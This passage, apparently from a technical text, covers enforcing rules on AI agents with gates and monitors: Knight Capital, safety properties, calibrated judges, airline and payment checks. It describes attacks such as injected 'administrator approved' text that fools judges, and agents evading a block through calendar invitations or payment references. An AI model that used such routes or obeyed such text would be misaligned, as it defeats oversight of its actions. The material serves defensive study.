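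Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in a program that sent orders to the market. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's program, SMARS, divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. It should have stopped when the child orders had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting arrived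 on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which could then send child orders without ever stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. The market's accounts still balanced, because each trade had a buyer and a seller.

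The SEC's order identifies a simple missing check, a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If a customer orders *N* shares, *f* is the number already traded and *o* the number in child orders still waiting, the monitor should ensure that

*f* + *o* ≤ *N*.

For an order of 1,000 shares with 700 traded and 200 waiting, the check would allow a child order for up to 100 more shares. The old count worked similarly, but it was part of the program it was supposed to stop, so a change to that program disabled it. A separate check at the exit from SMARS would not have failed for that reason.

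Knight had other controls, but most were in the wrong place. Several checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, when the orders were still correct. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. A limit on the price of orders did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the limit would have triggered almost immediately. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that showed positions only after the trades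 had happened, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight could have safely stopped sending orders, but it had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect the program.

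Knight agreed to pay $12 million, as the SEC (2013) announced in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Choosing the limits

A monitor can easily compare an order with a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit. Suppose a customer usually buys 100 shares and her broker blocks orders above 5,000. If she types 1,000 by mistake, the order goes through. A limit of 500 would catch the mistake but would also block her order on a day when she means to buy 1,000. The mistaken order and the intended one are identical, so no size limit can block one and allow the other.

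Regulators still find firms that set their limits or other controls badly. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable capital limits, left certain types of order out of their price checks, or relied on outside companies' controls without understanding them. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that some firms also failed to document why their limits were reasonable. A limit can still cap the loss from an order that nobody meant to place, and a spending limit can do the same for an AI agent.

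## An assistant that sends e-mail and moves money: which rules can be checked exactly

A gate can enforce a spending limit on an AI agent exactly, but users also want rules that no counter can check. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, works out where the line falls. His example is an assistant that sends e-mail and transfers money for its user under three rules:

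1. The privacy rule: never e-mail personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
2. The daily cap: never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
3. The revocation rule: send nothing after the user has withdrawn the assistant's access.

The gate has to check each action before it takes effect, because the assistant cannot unsend an e-mail and may not be able to recover a payment.

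### A counter and a flag

To enforce the daily cap, the gate keeps a counter for each combination of recipient and day. Suppose the cap is *c*, the assistant proposes a transfer of *v*, and *s* is the total it has already sent to that recipient that day. The gate blocks the transfer if

*s* + *v* > *c*.

Otherwise it allows the transfer and adds *v* to *s*. The revocation rule needs only a flag, which switches on when the user revokes access. While the flag is on, the gate blocks everything the assistant tries to send. With a cap of £500, two days might go like this:

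| Time | Event | Anna's counter beforehand | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Transfer of £300 to Anna | £0 | Allows it |
| Monday 12:00 | Transfer of £250 to Anna | £300 | Blocks it, since the total would be £550 |
| Monday 12:05 | Transfer of £200 to Anna | £300 | Allows it, since the total is exactly £500 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Transfer of £100 to Anna | £0 | Allows it |
| Tuesday 09:30 | The user revokes access | £100 | Switches the flag on |
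| Tuesday 09:31 | E-mail to Anna | £100 | Blocks it |

Tuesday's transfer starts a new counter, so the gate never has to reset an old one. The gate does need a trusted clock, because if the assistant could supply the date itself, it could give every payment a different date and never reach the cap.

These checks are exact because somebody decided beforehand what the terms mean. "Revoked" might mean that the user pressed a particular button, so the flag stays off if he writes "let's leave the e-mails for now" instead. If "recipient" means an account number, a supplier with two accounts can receive twice the cap. The assistant could also send £500 to each of twenty people without breaking the rule. Ray's method can include another counter for the total across all recipients, but a designer has to think of adding it.

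Part of the privacy rule is just as easy to check, since a program can look up the recipient in the approved list. Deciding whether the e-mail contains personal data is harder. A program can search for anything that looks like a telephone number, but it will also find a company's switchboard number. It will miss "the woman above the bakery who has just had twins", which identifies somebody without a name or a number. Ray therefore leaves this question to a judge.

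### Violations that show in a finite history

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and many operating-system protections do. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a *safety property*, which means that every violation happens at a definite step and nothing the program does later can undo it. The daily cap is a safety property because one particular transfer takes the total over £500.

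The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety" and doesn't depend on how serious the harm is. It reflects the limits of a monitor, which can use only the events that have actually happened so far and must flag a violation after a finite number of steps.

Schneider's simplest example is a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. The revocation flag works the same way.

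Rules about leaking information are harder to check. Suppose a colleague asks the assistant when its user is free, and it answers "Thursday". That answer reveals something about a private appointment on Tuesday only if the assistant would have answered differently without the appointment. The monitor can't check this because it records only the answer the assistant actually gave. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, as data-flow labels do for coding agents. Such a rule can also block harmless messages.

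Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties that depend on time. The rule "No customer waits more than sixty seconds for a reply" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. It could enforce a limit of sixty program steps, because it can stop the program before the sixty-first.

The monitor also has to see every action the rule covers. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An assistant could send a message by putting text in a calendar invitation, a comment on a shared document or the reference line of a payment. If the designer's definition of "send" omits payment references, the assistant can still use them to send messages after the user revokes access.

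### Why no gate can guarantee a confirmation

A gate that blocked every transfer would enforce the daily cap, but it would also block transfers that comply with the cap. Ray therefore requires that the gate never let the assistant complete a violation, and that it never block or alter an action if the assistant's whole course of action complies with the rule.

He proves that a gate can meet both requirements for a safety property if its memory and available tests are enough to recognize which histories are still permitted, and that no gate can meet both for any other rule. The proof assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions it cannot answer itself, such as whether an e-mail contains personal data.

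The first half of the proof shows how a gate can enforce any safety property: it tracks the history and blocks exactly those steps that would complete a violation. The second half supposes that the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless history breaks the rule, although every finite beginning of that history could still be continued in a way that complies. At each step, the gate therefore has to allow the next action, and so it allows the entire forbidden history.

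Ray's example of such a rule is "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the assistant pays a hotel and no confirmation arrives that day, it has not yet broken the rule, because the hotel may confirm tomorrow. The same is true on every later day. The confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, but blocking it will sometimes stop a payment that the hotel would have confirmed.

Theorists have described monitors called edit automata that can enforce this rule by holding the payment back and releasing it when the confirmation arrives. This works only if the payment can wait. If the hotel confirms only after it has the money, the monitor will never release the payment and the hotel will never confirm.

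A designer can instead choose a similar rule that a gate can enforce. The rule could require the assistant to get the confirmation before it pays, or to do nothing else after paying until the confirmation arrives. In Schneider's version of the second rule, once a customer has paid, the monitor stops the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

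### Checking the rules themselves

Someone may mistakenly write a rule that can never block anything. For example, they might write that the gate should block a transfer when the recipient's total is both above £500 and below £400. A program that finds such mistakes before the assistant goes into service would be useful.

Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine in advance whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The gate can still enforce these rules step by step.

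The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed numbers, never with each other. Ray's restricted language also keeps a separate counter for each recipient. If the cap is £500 and payments are in whole pounds, all totals above £500 are equivalent, so the checking program needs to consider only 502 cases, one for each total from £0 to £500 and one for anything higher. Because the same rule applies separately to each recipient, checking it for one recipient covers them all. The language can still express daily caps, limits on the number of messages and the revocation rule.

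### Choosing a threshold for a judge

For the privacy rule, a judge reads each proposed e-mail and gives it a risk score. The gate blocks the e-mail if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold leads to fewer misses but more false blocks. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off.

Ray checked his formulas on a simulated judge whose scores follow two bell curves, one for harmless actions and one for violations, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. For that judge the trade-off works out as follows:

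| Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best possible curve for a given body of information. The gate should block when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a harmless action. Ray points out that combining judges or processing the same information further cannot improve on this curve. The judge would need new information, such as a record of what the patient in the biopsy example had agreed to.

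Small miss rates can add up over a long task. Suppose the assistant attempts ten violations and the judge misses each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

To bring this probability down to 5%, the judge could miss only about 0.5% of violations, and at that miss rate the simulated judge would block 53% of harmless actions. If only one step in ten is a violation on average, the original 5% miss rate gives a probability of about 5% over the ten steps.

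The errors may well not be independent. If the assistant proposes the same e-mail ten times, the judge will probably give it a similar score each time. If the judge misses all ten violations or none, the probability of at least one miss stays at 5%. However the errors are related, this probability cannot exceed 50%, the sum of the ten separate probabilities.

### The conformal certificate

In practice nobody knows a judge's exact curve. Ray uses a method called conformal calibration to choose a threshold from examples:

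1. Collect *n* actions that are known to break the rule, and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, *δ*.
3. Calculate (*n* + 1)*δ* and round it down to a whole number, *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is zero, block everything.

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. If the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if its score is below the fifth-lowest score among the examples, which has a probability of at most 5%. This limit holds however good the judge is and whatever the shape of the curve, but with a bad judge the gate must block many more harmless actions to reach the same miss rate.

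The method assumes that the violations the gate will be used on are *exchangeable* with the examples, which means roughly that nobody could tell from the statistics which group a violation came from. Nasdaq Clearing relied on a similar assumption when it used past price changes to set its margins. The guarantee holds only on average over the samples the designer might have collected, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate. Somebody also has to decide which examples broke the rule.

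Low targets require many examples. With a target of 5%, the method blocks everything until it has 19 examples. If the designer divides the 5% over ten steps, the target for each step is 0.5%, and the method needs at least 199 examples. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division, but those tasks must be like the ones the assistant will face.

An attacker can deliberately make the examples unrepresentative. Ray took 35 violations and added to each a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. He kept the threshold at 0.5 and compared the miss rates of 11 judges with and without the text. The miss rate clearly rose for eight of them, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Google's Gemma 2 9B went from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed fewer violations with the added text, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

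If designers have a proven limit on how much an attack can raise the miss rate, they can subtract it from the target miss rate before calibrating. Ray's experiment cannot establish that limit because it used only one text, and an attacker may find a more effective one. This kind of attack does not affect the daily cap or the revocation rule, because the counter and the flag do not depend on a message's wording.

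### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The calculations so far treat the assistant's proposals as fixed, but an assistant may react when a gate blocks it. Suppose two assistants behave identically without a gate and receive the same scores from the judge. When the gate blocks an e-mail that contains a client's address, one assistant gives up and the other puts the address in a calendar invitation. Developers cannot detect this difference from records of behaviour without a gate, however many they have. Ray proves that such records are not enough to work out how many harmless actions a gate must block to reach a given level of safety, so developers have to run the assistant with the gate in place.

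A gate can also use the risk score of a proposal it has blocked to assess the agent's next one. In a small model that Ray analysed, 80% of the proposals with a high risk score are violations, compared with 20% of those with a low score. Whenever the gate blocks a proposal, the agent makes another, which always gets the same low score. This second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low score.

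Ray calculated the fewest harmless proposals a gate would have to block per task, on average, to keep the risk of a violation at 5%. The minimum was 0.55 for a gate that stored the earlier score, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and whether the proposal was the first or second, and 1.14 for one that applied a single threshold throughout. The model's numbers are invented, but they show why a gate may need memory even when it relies on a judge.

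### How real judges performed

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 user requests and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, a set of tasks for studying prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. He measured each judge by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, compared with about 0.96 for the simulated judge.

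At a target miss rate of 5%, every calibrated threshold blocked everything because the sample was too small. The method needs 19 violations for calibration, but Ray used half of the 35 violations for testing, which left at most 18. The results are more informative about the judges at a 10% target, where Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless items.

The test also left out the complete tool calls and the conversations that led to them, which a real gate would have. Its items were only instructions that a user or attacker might write. Some of the attackers' goals don't show where they came from, so even a careful person might mistake them for ordinary requests.

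Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Each pair had the same call and the same instruction, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted source. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. Given the source as well, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) gave the unauthorized call the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108. To recognize a lack of consent, a judge therefore needs to see where the instruction came from and be able to use that information.

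Judges did better on a set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together himself, though these cases may have been clearer than real ones. At a target of 10%, the 7-billion-parameter judge missed about 6% of the violations and blocked 3% of the harmless calls. Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta trained to recognize harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in this set and 46% of those in AgentDojo, and blocked about 10% of the harmless calls in both. A filter trained for one kind of harm may be much worse at recognizing another.

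Finally, Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo tasks under attack and compared 949 attempts with a gate to 949 without one.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0% |
| Gate with the 7-billion-parameter judge | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
| Gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also stop most attacks, so the 3-billion-parameter judge may not be the better protection it appears to be. The agent still completed 18% of its tasks, which suggests that the judge was not blocking calls purely at random. In the workplace tasks, however, no attack succeeded even without a gate. There the 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16% without preventing any successful attacks. The reduction with the 7-billion-parameter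 judge was small enough to be due to chance. The two gates also used different thresholds, so the comparison does not show that the smaller model is a better judge.

In a second run of 389 attempts, the gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without the gate, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it. Ray regards these five as proof that blocking can lead an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but he reports that results varied slightly when he repeated the test, so some of the five may be due to chance.

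### Privacy norms in temporal logic

Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for a judge by writing rules about meaning in a form that a program can check. One attempt starts from *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that information is private or public only relative to a setting, as with the biopsy result. In this theory, a norm specifies the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for passing it on.

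*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expressed such norms in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "previously" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. It showed that this logic could capture many of the privacy requirements in American laws on health records, financial data and children's data. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) expressed the requirements of the health law (HIPAA) and the financial law (the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, GLBA) in a similar way.

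A norm for the biopsy message might be that, whenever the assistant sends message *m* to person *q*,

contains(*m*, *r*'s diagnosis) → treats(*q*, *r*) or previously consented(*r*, *q*).

In words, if the message contains *r*'s diagnosis, then *q* must be treating *r*, or *r* must have agreed earlier that *q* could receive it. This is a safety property, because the gate can check it using only the present message and the past. If the assistant tries to send the diagnosis to an employer without the patient's consent, the gate can block the message before any harm occurs.

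Other legal requirements depend on what happens later. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a presentation on the theory, analyzes a GLBA clause that requires a bank to notify customers if it shares their data with unaffiliated companies, either before or after sharing it. As the presentation words it, the clause has no deadline, so a gate cannot enforce it, for the same reason that it cannot guarantee the hotel's confirmation. The gate could require the bank to notify customers first, but that would forbid sharing the data first and notifying them later, which the law allows.

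The main objection is that someone must still supply the labels. Applying the formula requires a label for whether *m* contains a diagnosis, and "she won't be back before the summer, and I'd start looking for a replacement" may reveal one without naming it. Roles can be just as unclear, since a colleague may also be a close friend who drives the patient to hospital. HIPAA allows some disclosures if a professional believes in good faith that they are necessary to prevent a serious threat, but messages don't come labelled with whether the sender holds that belief. If a language model supplies these labels, its errors can make the gate allow or block the wrong messages.

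The norms may also change. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) describes how programmable privacy rules often don't match users' expectations, which keep shifting. It proposes translating those expectations into rules in Datalog, a logic language that a computer can evaluate. This could keep the rules closer to common opinion, but they may still not fit a patient who has asked for something unusual.

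Even so, the logic reduces what the judge has to decide. "Does this message contain a diagnosis?" is a narrower question than "Does this message violate someone's privacy?", and the hospital's records may show who is treating the patient. Designers can also test a judge more easily on a narrow question, because people are more likely to agree on the correct answer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a proof of safety, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ray regards many existing guardrails for agents as instances of guaranteed safe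 AI, although their developers usually report how often violations occur instead of proving that violations are impossible.

The earlier proof about a vehicle and a wall has the same structure. Its world model is a law of motion, its specification is that the vehicle does not hit the wall, and its verifier is a theorem prover. People may question whether the model is accurate, but they agree on what hitting a wall means.

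When a harm depends on meaning, the specification is what people dispute. A verifier can prove that an assistant satisfies a formula for "does not betray a confidence", but the proof is only as useful as the formula. If the formula leaves out hints, an assistant that reveals secrets by hinting will pass. An engineer can test whether a pressure difference indicates flow in a cooling circuit, but people who disagree about what counts as a betrayal have no comparable test to settle the question.

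*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* supports using formal contracts for agents but lists automatically translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. It cites ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents and had a recall of 90.1%. That is useful for a first draft, but it implies that the system missed about one rule in ten, and a gate using the extracted rules would not enforce the missing ones.

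Language models can help draft formal rules. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) describes experiments in which models turned plain English into such rules through repeated prompting and checking. He warns that a model may misread the context and that subtle errors in its rules could undermine the guarantee, so people have to review them. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from a formal rule, or applying it to particular cases, to see whether it matches what its writers meant. These tests can reveal a mistake, but a person still has to recognize that the result is wrong.

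An instruction may also combine conditions that a program can check with others that depend on meaning. In an example from the three-layer paper, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check the residents' wellbeing, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A program can check the deadline and the rest periods against a clock and a timetable, but it has no similar reference for checking whether a resident needs water. If a language model judged that instead, any proof that the robot followed its instructions would depend on the judgement being right.

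## Customer service and shopping agents: checks on records, prices and spending limits

Customer-service and shopping agents do most of their work by changing records, such as bookings, orders and payments. A program can read those records, so it can check some of an agent's actions exactly.

### Airline rules as conditions on a database

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tried this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and an agent uses tools to change a mock airline's database. The agent receives the airline's policy as a document, but the tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool may check only that a booking exists, so it will cancel one even if the policy forbids it. The agent then gets no error message and may tell the customer that all went well. In 78% of the failures by gpt-4o-mini,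 a small OpenAI model, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

The researchers put four gates between the agent and its tools. Each is a small Python function that compares a proposed call with the current database. It calls no language model and changes nothing. One gate enforces the rule that the number of passengers on a booking cannot change. If *p* is the number in the database and *q* the number in the proposed call, the gate rejects any call to the passenger-updating tool for which

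*q* ≠ *p*.

Suppose a booking is for two people. The gate allows a call that corrects the spelling of one name and rejects a call that adds a third. It would also allow the agent to replace Anna with Ben, even if the customer had not asked for that, because the booking would still have two passengers.

The cancellation gate checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Another gate checks baggage changes, and the last one prevents the agent from changing a record it has not read.

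| Share of tasks solved | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 250 attempts | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with 750 new attempts | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, solved in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 attempts | 61.2% | 71.6% |

GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, though it is no longer current. The researchers ran that comparison only once, and the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points.

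They counted blocked calls rather than measuring how often the agents broke the policy with and without gates. The gates blocked 132 calls from gpt-4o-mini, spread over 83 of its 250 attempts, and also blocked calls in 43 of GPT-5.2's attempts. A correctly written gate stops every violation of its own rule unless it crashes, in which case the call goes through. Auto GCAS similarly does nothing when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

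### Why blocking a call can help the agent succeed

Ray's gates, which relied on judges, reduced the number of tasks his agent completed. The airline gates increased task completion because there the forbidden action itself made the task fail. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. If a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the policy, the correct database still contains the booking, so an agent that cancels it fails whatever else it does. When a gate rejects the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent receives a reason, so it can refuse the request or look for something the policy allows.

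In one task, the customer tries to get a cancellation by lying about when events happened. Agents with the gate solved this task in all 16 attempts, and agents without it in at most one of 16. The lie did not affect the gate because it took the facts from the database.

Part of the improvement may come from the explanation the gate returns when it blocks a call, rather than from the block itself. Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that rejects calls without explanation. They also did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work as well, although that could hardly help an agent that has the date wrong. They developed and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

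### Where the gates did nothing, or did harm

The gates blocked something in 26 of the 50 tasks, and on those tasks gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. On the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, gates could add little. The agent solved 37 of 64 attempts with gates and 40 without them, mainly because a programming error in a gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On a third set of tasks, where bad calls usually produce an error message, a gate blocked nothing in 200 cases.

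The researchers then counted a blocked airline call as correctly blocked if the benchmark's reference solution did not contain that call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate is as small and predictable as the others, but 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong, presumably because its condition did not match the policy. ONR warns its inspectors about this kind of specification error. The audit would count a block as correct if the call was permitted but unnecessary. It also gives no miss rate, because it did not look for violations that the gates allowed.

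Even a correct block can leave an agent stuck. In one task, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection instead of finding a plan that complied, and failed all five attempts. With GPT-5.2, three tasks in which gates fired went worse than before, which suggests that gates chosen for one model may block another too often.

### What a customer signs

An airline can write one policy for all its customers, but a shopping agent has to follow instructions that differ with every purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, turns part of an instruction into a digitally signed record called a *mandate*. The signature is a code computed from the record's text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

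AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, and to the companies that process the payment. A customer who is present approves the finished cart. A customer who will be away signs "open" mandates containing conditions, and the agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular cart.

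AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The customer therefore gives her approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and ordinary program code must carry out every check.

The conditions in an open mandate are ones that such code can evaluate:

- The merchant is on a list.
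- Each item's identification number is on a list of acceptable items, and the quantity is right.
- The payment is within a range.
- Repeated payments stay within a total budget, which requires a running total like the one for Ray's daily cap.
- The payment date is within a set period.

Developers can add other kinds of conditions, but they must supply an algorithm to evaluate each one. A merchant or wallet that does not recognize a condition must treat it as failed.

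### A purchase that passes every check

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase of gold sneakers for $199, with a $200 spending cap and one permitted merchant. Suppose the customer is a nurse who has told her agent that she needs shoes for twelve-hour shifts on wet floors. The agent finds the sneakers and prepares the mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the agent places the order after she leaves for work.

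| What is compared | Who checks it | Mandate | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Merchant and wallet | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Item | Merchant | Gold sneaker, women's size 9, one pair | The same |
| Price | Wallet | At most 20,000 cents | 19,900 cents |
| Cart | Merchant and payment processor | Code computed from the cart | The same code |

The payment goes through, the shoes arrive, and she slips the first time she walks on a wet floor, even though every check was correct. The mandates prove that somebody with access to her key approved the shoe, the merchant and the spending limit, and that the purchase stayed within those terms, but not that she understood them or that the shoe suited her work.

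The mistake happened before she signed. She mentioned wet floors in conversation, but the agent left them out of the mandates it wrote. AP2's specification doesn't cover how an agent works out what its customer wants. The documentation claims only that the conditions limit the damage if the agent chooses badly. Here the limit is $199, or less if she uses the shop's 30-day return policy.

A developer could add a condition for slip resistance if the shop's catalogue included a tested rating. "Comfortable after twelve hours" is harder to check, because nobody has an algorithm for it. An example in AP2's documentation falls in between. A customer wants concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000, and a list of acceptable seating blocks would capture much of that. If a merchant cannot tell whether a cart meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the customer back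 to approve the purchase herself.

American Express plans to protect customers against the errors of registered agents. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that, under the company's terms, a claim may still fail if the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", for example if she asked for the "best" product.

### Spending the same $200 twice

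The price limit in the example applies to a single payment. An agent that used the same open mandates for two carts at once could spend $398 while keeping each payment below $200. AP2 forbids this by requiring an agent to wait until a merchant or wallet has rejected one purchase before it tries another with the same mandate. But an agent taken over by an attacker may ignore the rule. The documentation suggests that ordinary code should guard the agent's signing key, and it allows wallets and payment companies to reject the second payment but does not require them to. The trusted base therefore includes either the agent provider's code or a payment company that chooses to check for repeat payments.

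Confusing units can also cause errors. AP2 defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, yet one example in the documentation sets a dollar limit of 100.50. A program that followed the definition would read this as about one dollar and block almost every purchase. A program that made the opposite mistake and read cents as dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit. Nasdaq Clearing made the same kind of error when it confused kronor with euros.

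AP2 is still at version 0.2, and its sample programs use imitation payment companies. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop it further. The specification explains how to check that mandates and receipts are genuine in a dispute, but not how to decide who should pay. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard has used a related framework, Verifiable Intent, in a live transaction in which an agent bought a cup of coffee.

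### A learned guardrail with a price to check it against

A monitor for a spending limit can be learned instead of written as a rule. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained ReGuard, a language model with one billion parameters, to recognize when an agent is heading for a point where it can no longer avoid failure, and to choose actions that keep it from getting there. ReGuard learned by trial and error in simulations, from the outcomes of its actions rather than anyone's opinion of the text. The researchers present the method as a way to prevent harms as serious as bankruptcy, but their shopping experiment tested only whether a cart's total was under a $50 budget at checkout. The safety margin was the budget minus the cart's total.

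The agent could remove at most five items, so an early mistake could be impossible to correct. Suppose a cart contains eight items priced at $40, $35, $30, $25, $21, $18, $16 and $14. Removing the five most expensive leaves a total of $48. If the agent removes the $14 item first, its four remaining removals can only bring the total down to $55, so the purchase has already failed four steps before checkout.

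ReGuard kept the cart under budget from seven of eight starting carts. The untrained version of the same model did so from five, and GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training for the task, did so from seven. Eight carts are too few to rank the models, but anyone can check the scores by adding up the prices.

This test scored ReGuard's own choices, not its ability to judge another agent's. The researchers measured its accuracy as a monitor in a driving simulation, where failure meant hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. ReGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of the actions from which its fallback could still recover. It also accepted 44% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover, because it overestimated its ability to do so. The researchers found these errors by running each simulated situation to the end.

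For the shopping cart, an exact rule would have been enough. If *T* is the cart's total, *r* the number of removals left and *L* the combined price of the *r* most expensive items, the agent can still finish under budget only if

*T* − *L* < 50.

A program can check this before every removal, and would have rejected the removal of the $14 item. Neither the rule nor ReGuard's score depends on what the items are for. If the $40 item is the medicine the customer came to buy, removing it still counts as a success.

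## Coding agents: checks on where data flows

A gate that checks an airline agent's tool calls can compare each proposed call with a database because the call names the booking and the change. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a computer, and the text of a command can tell a monitor much less about its effect. For example, `python build.py` could compile a program, delete a folder or send the customer list to a stranger, depending on the code in `build.py`.

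A monitor can instead track where data goes. *Information-flow control*, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps the label attached when a program copies the data or combines it with other data. It blocks any transfer to a destination that the label forbids.

### Labels that travel with data

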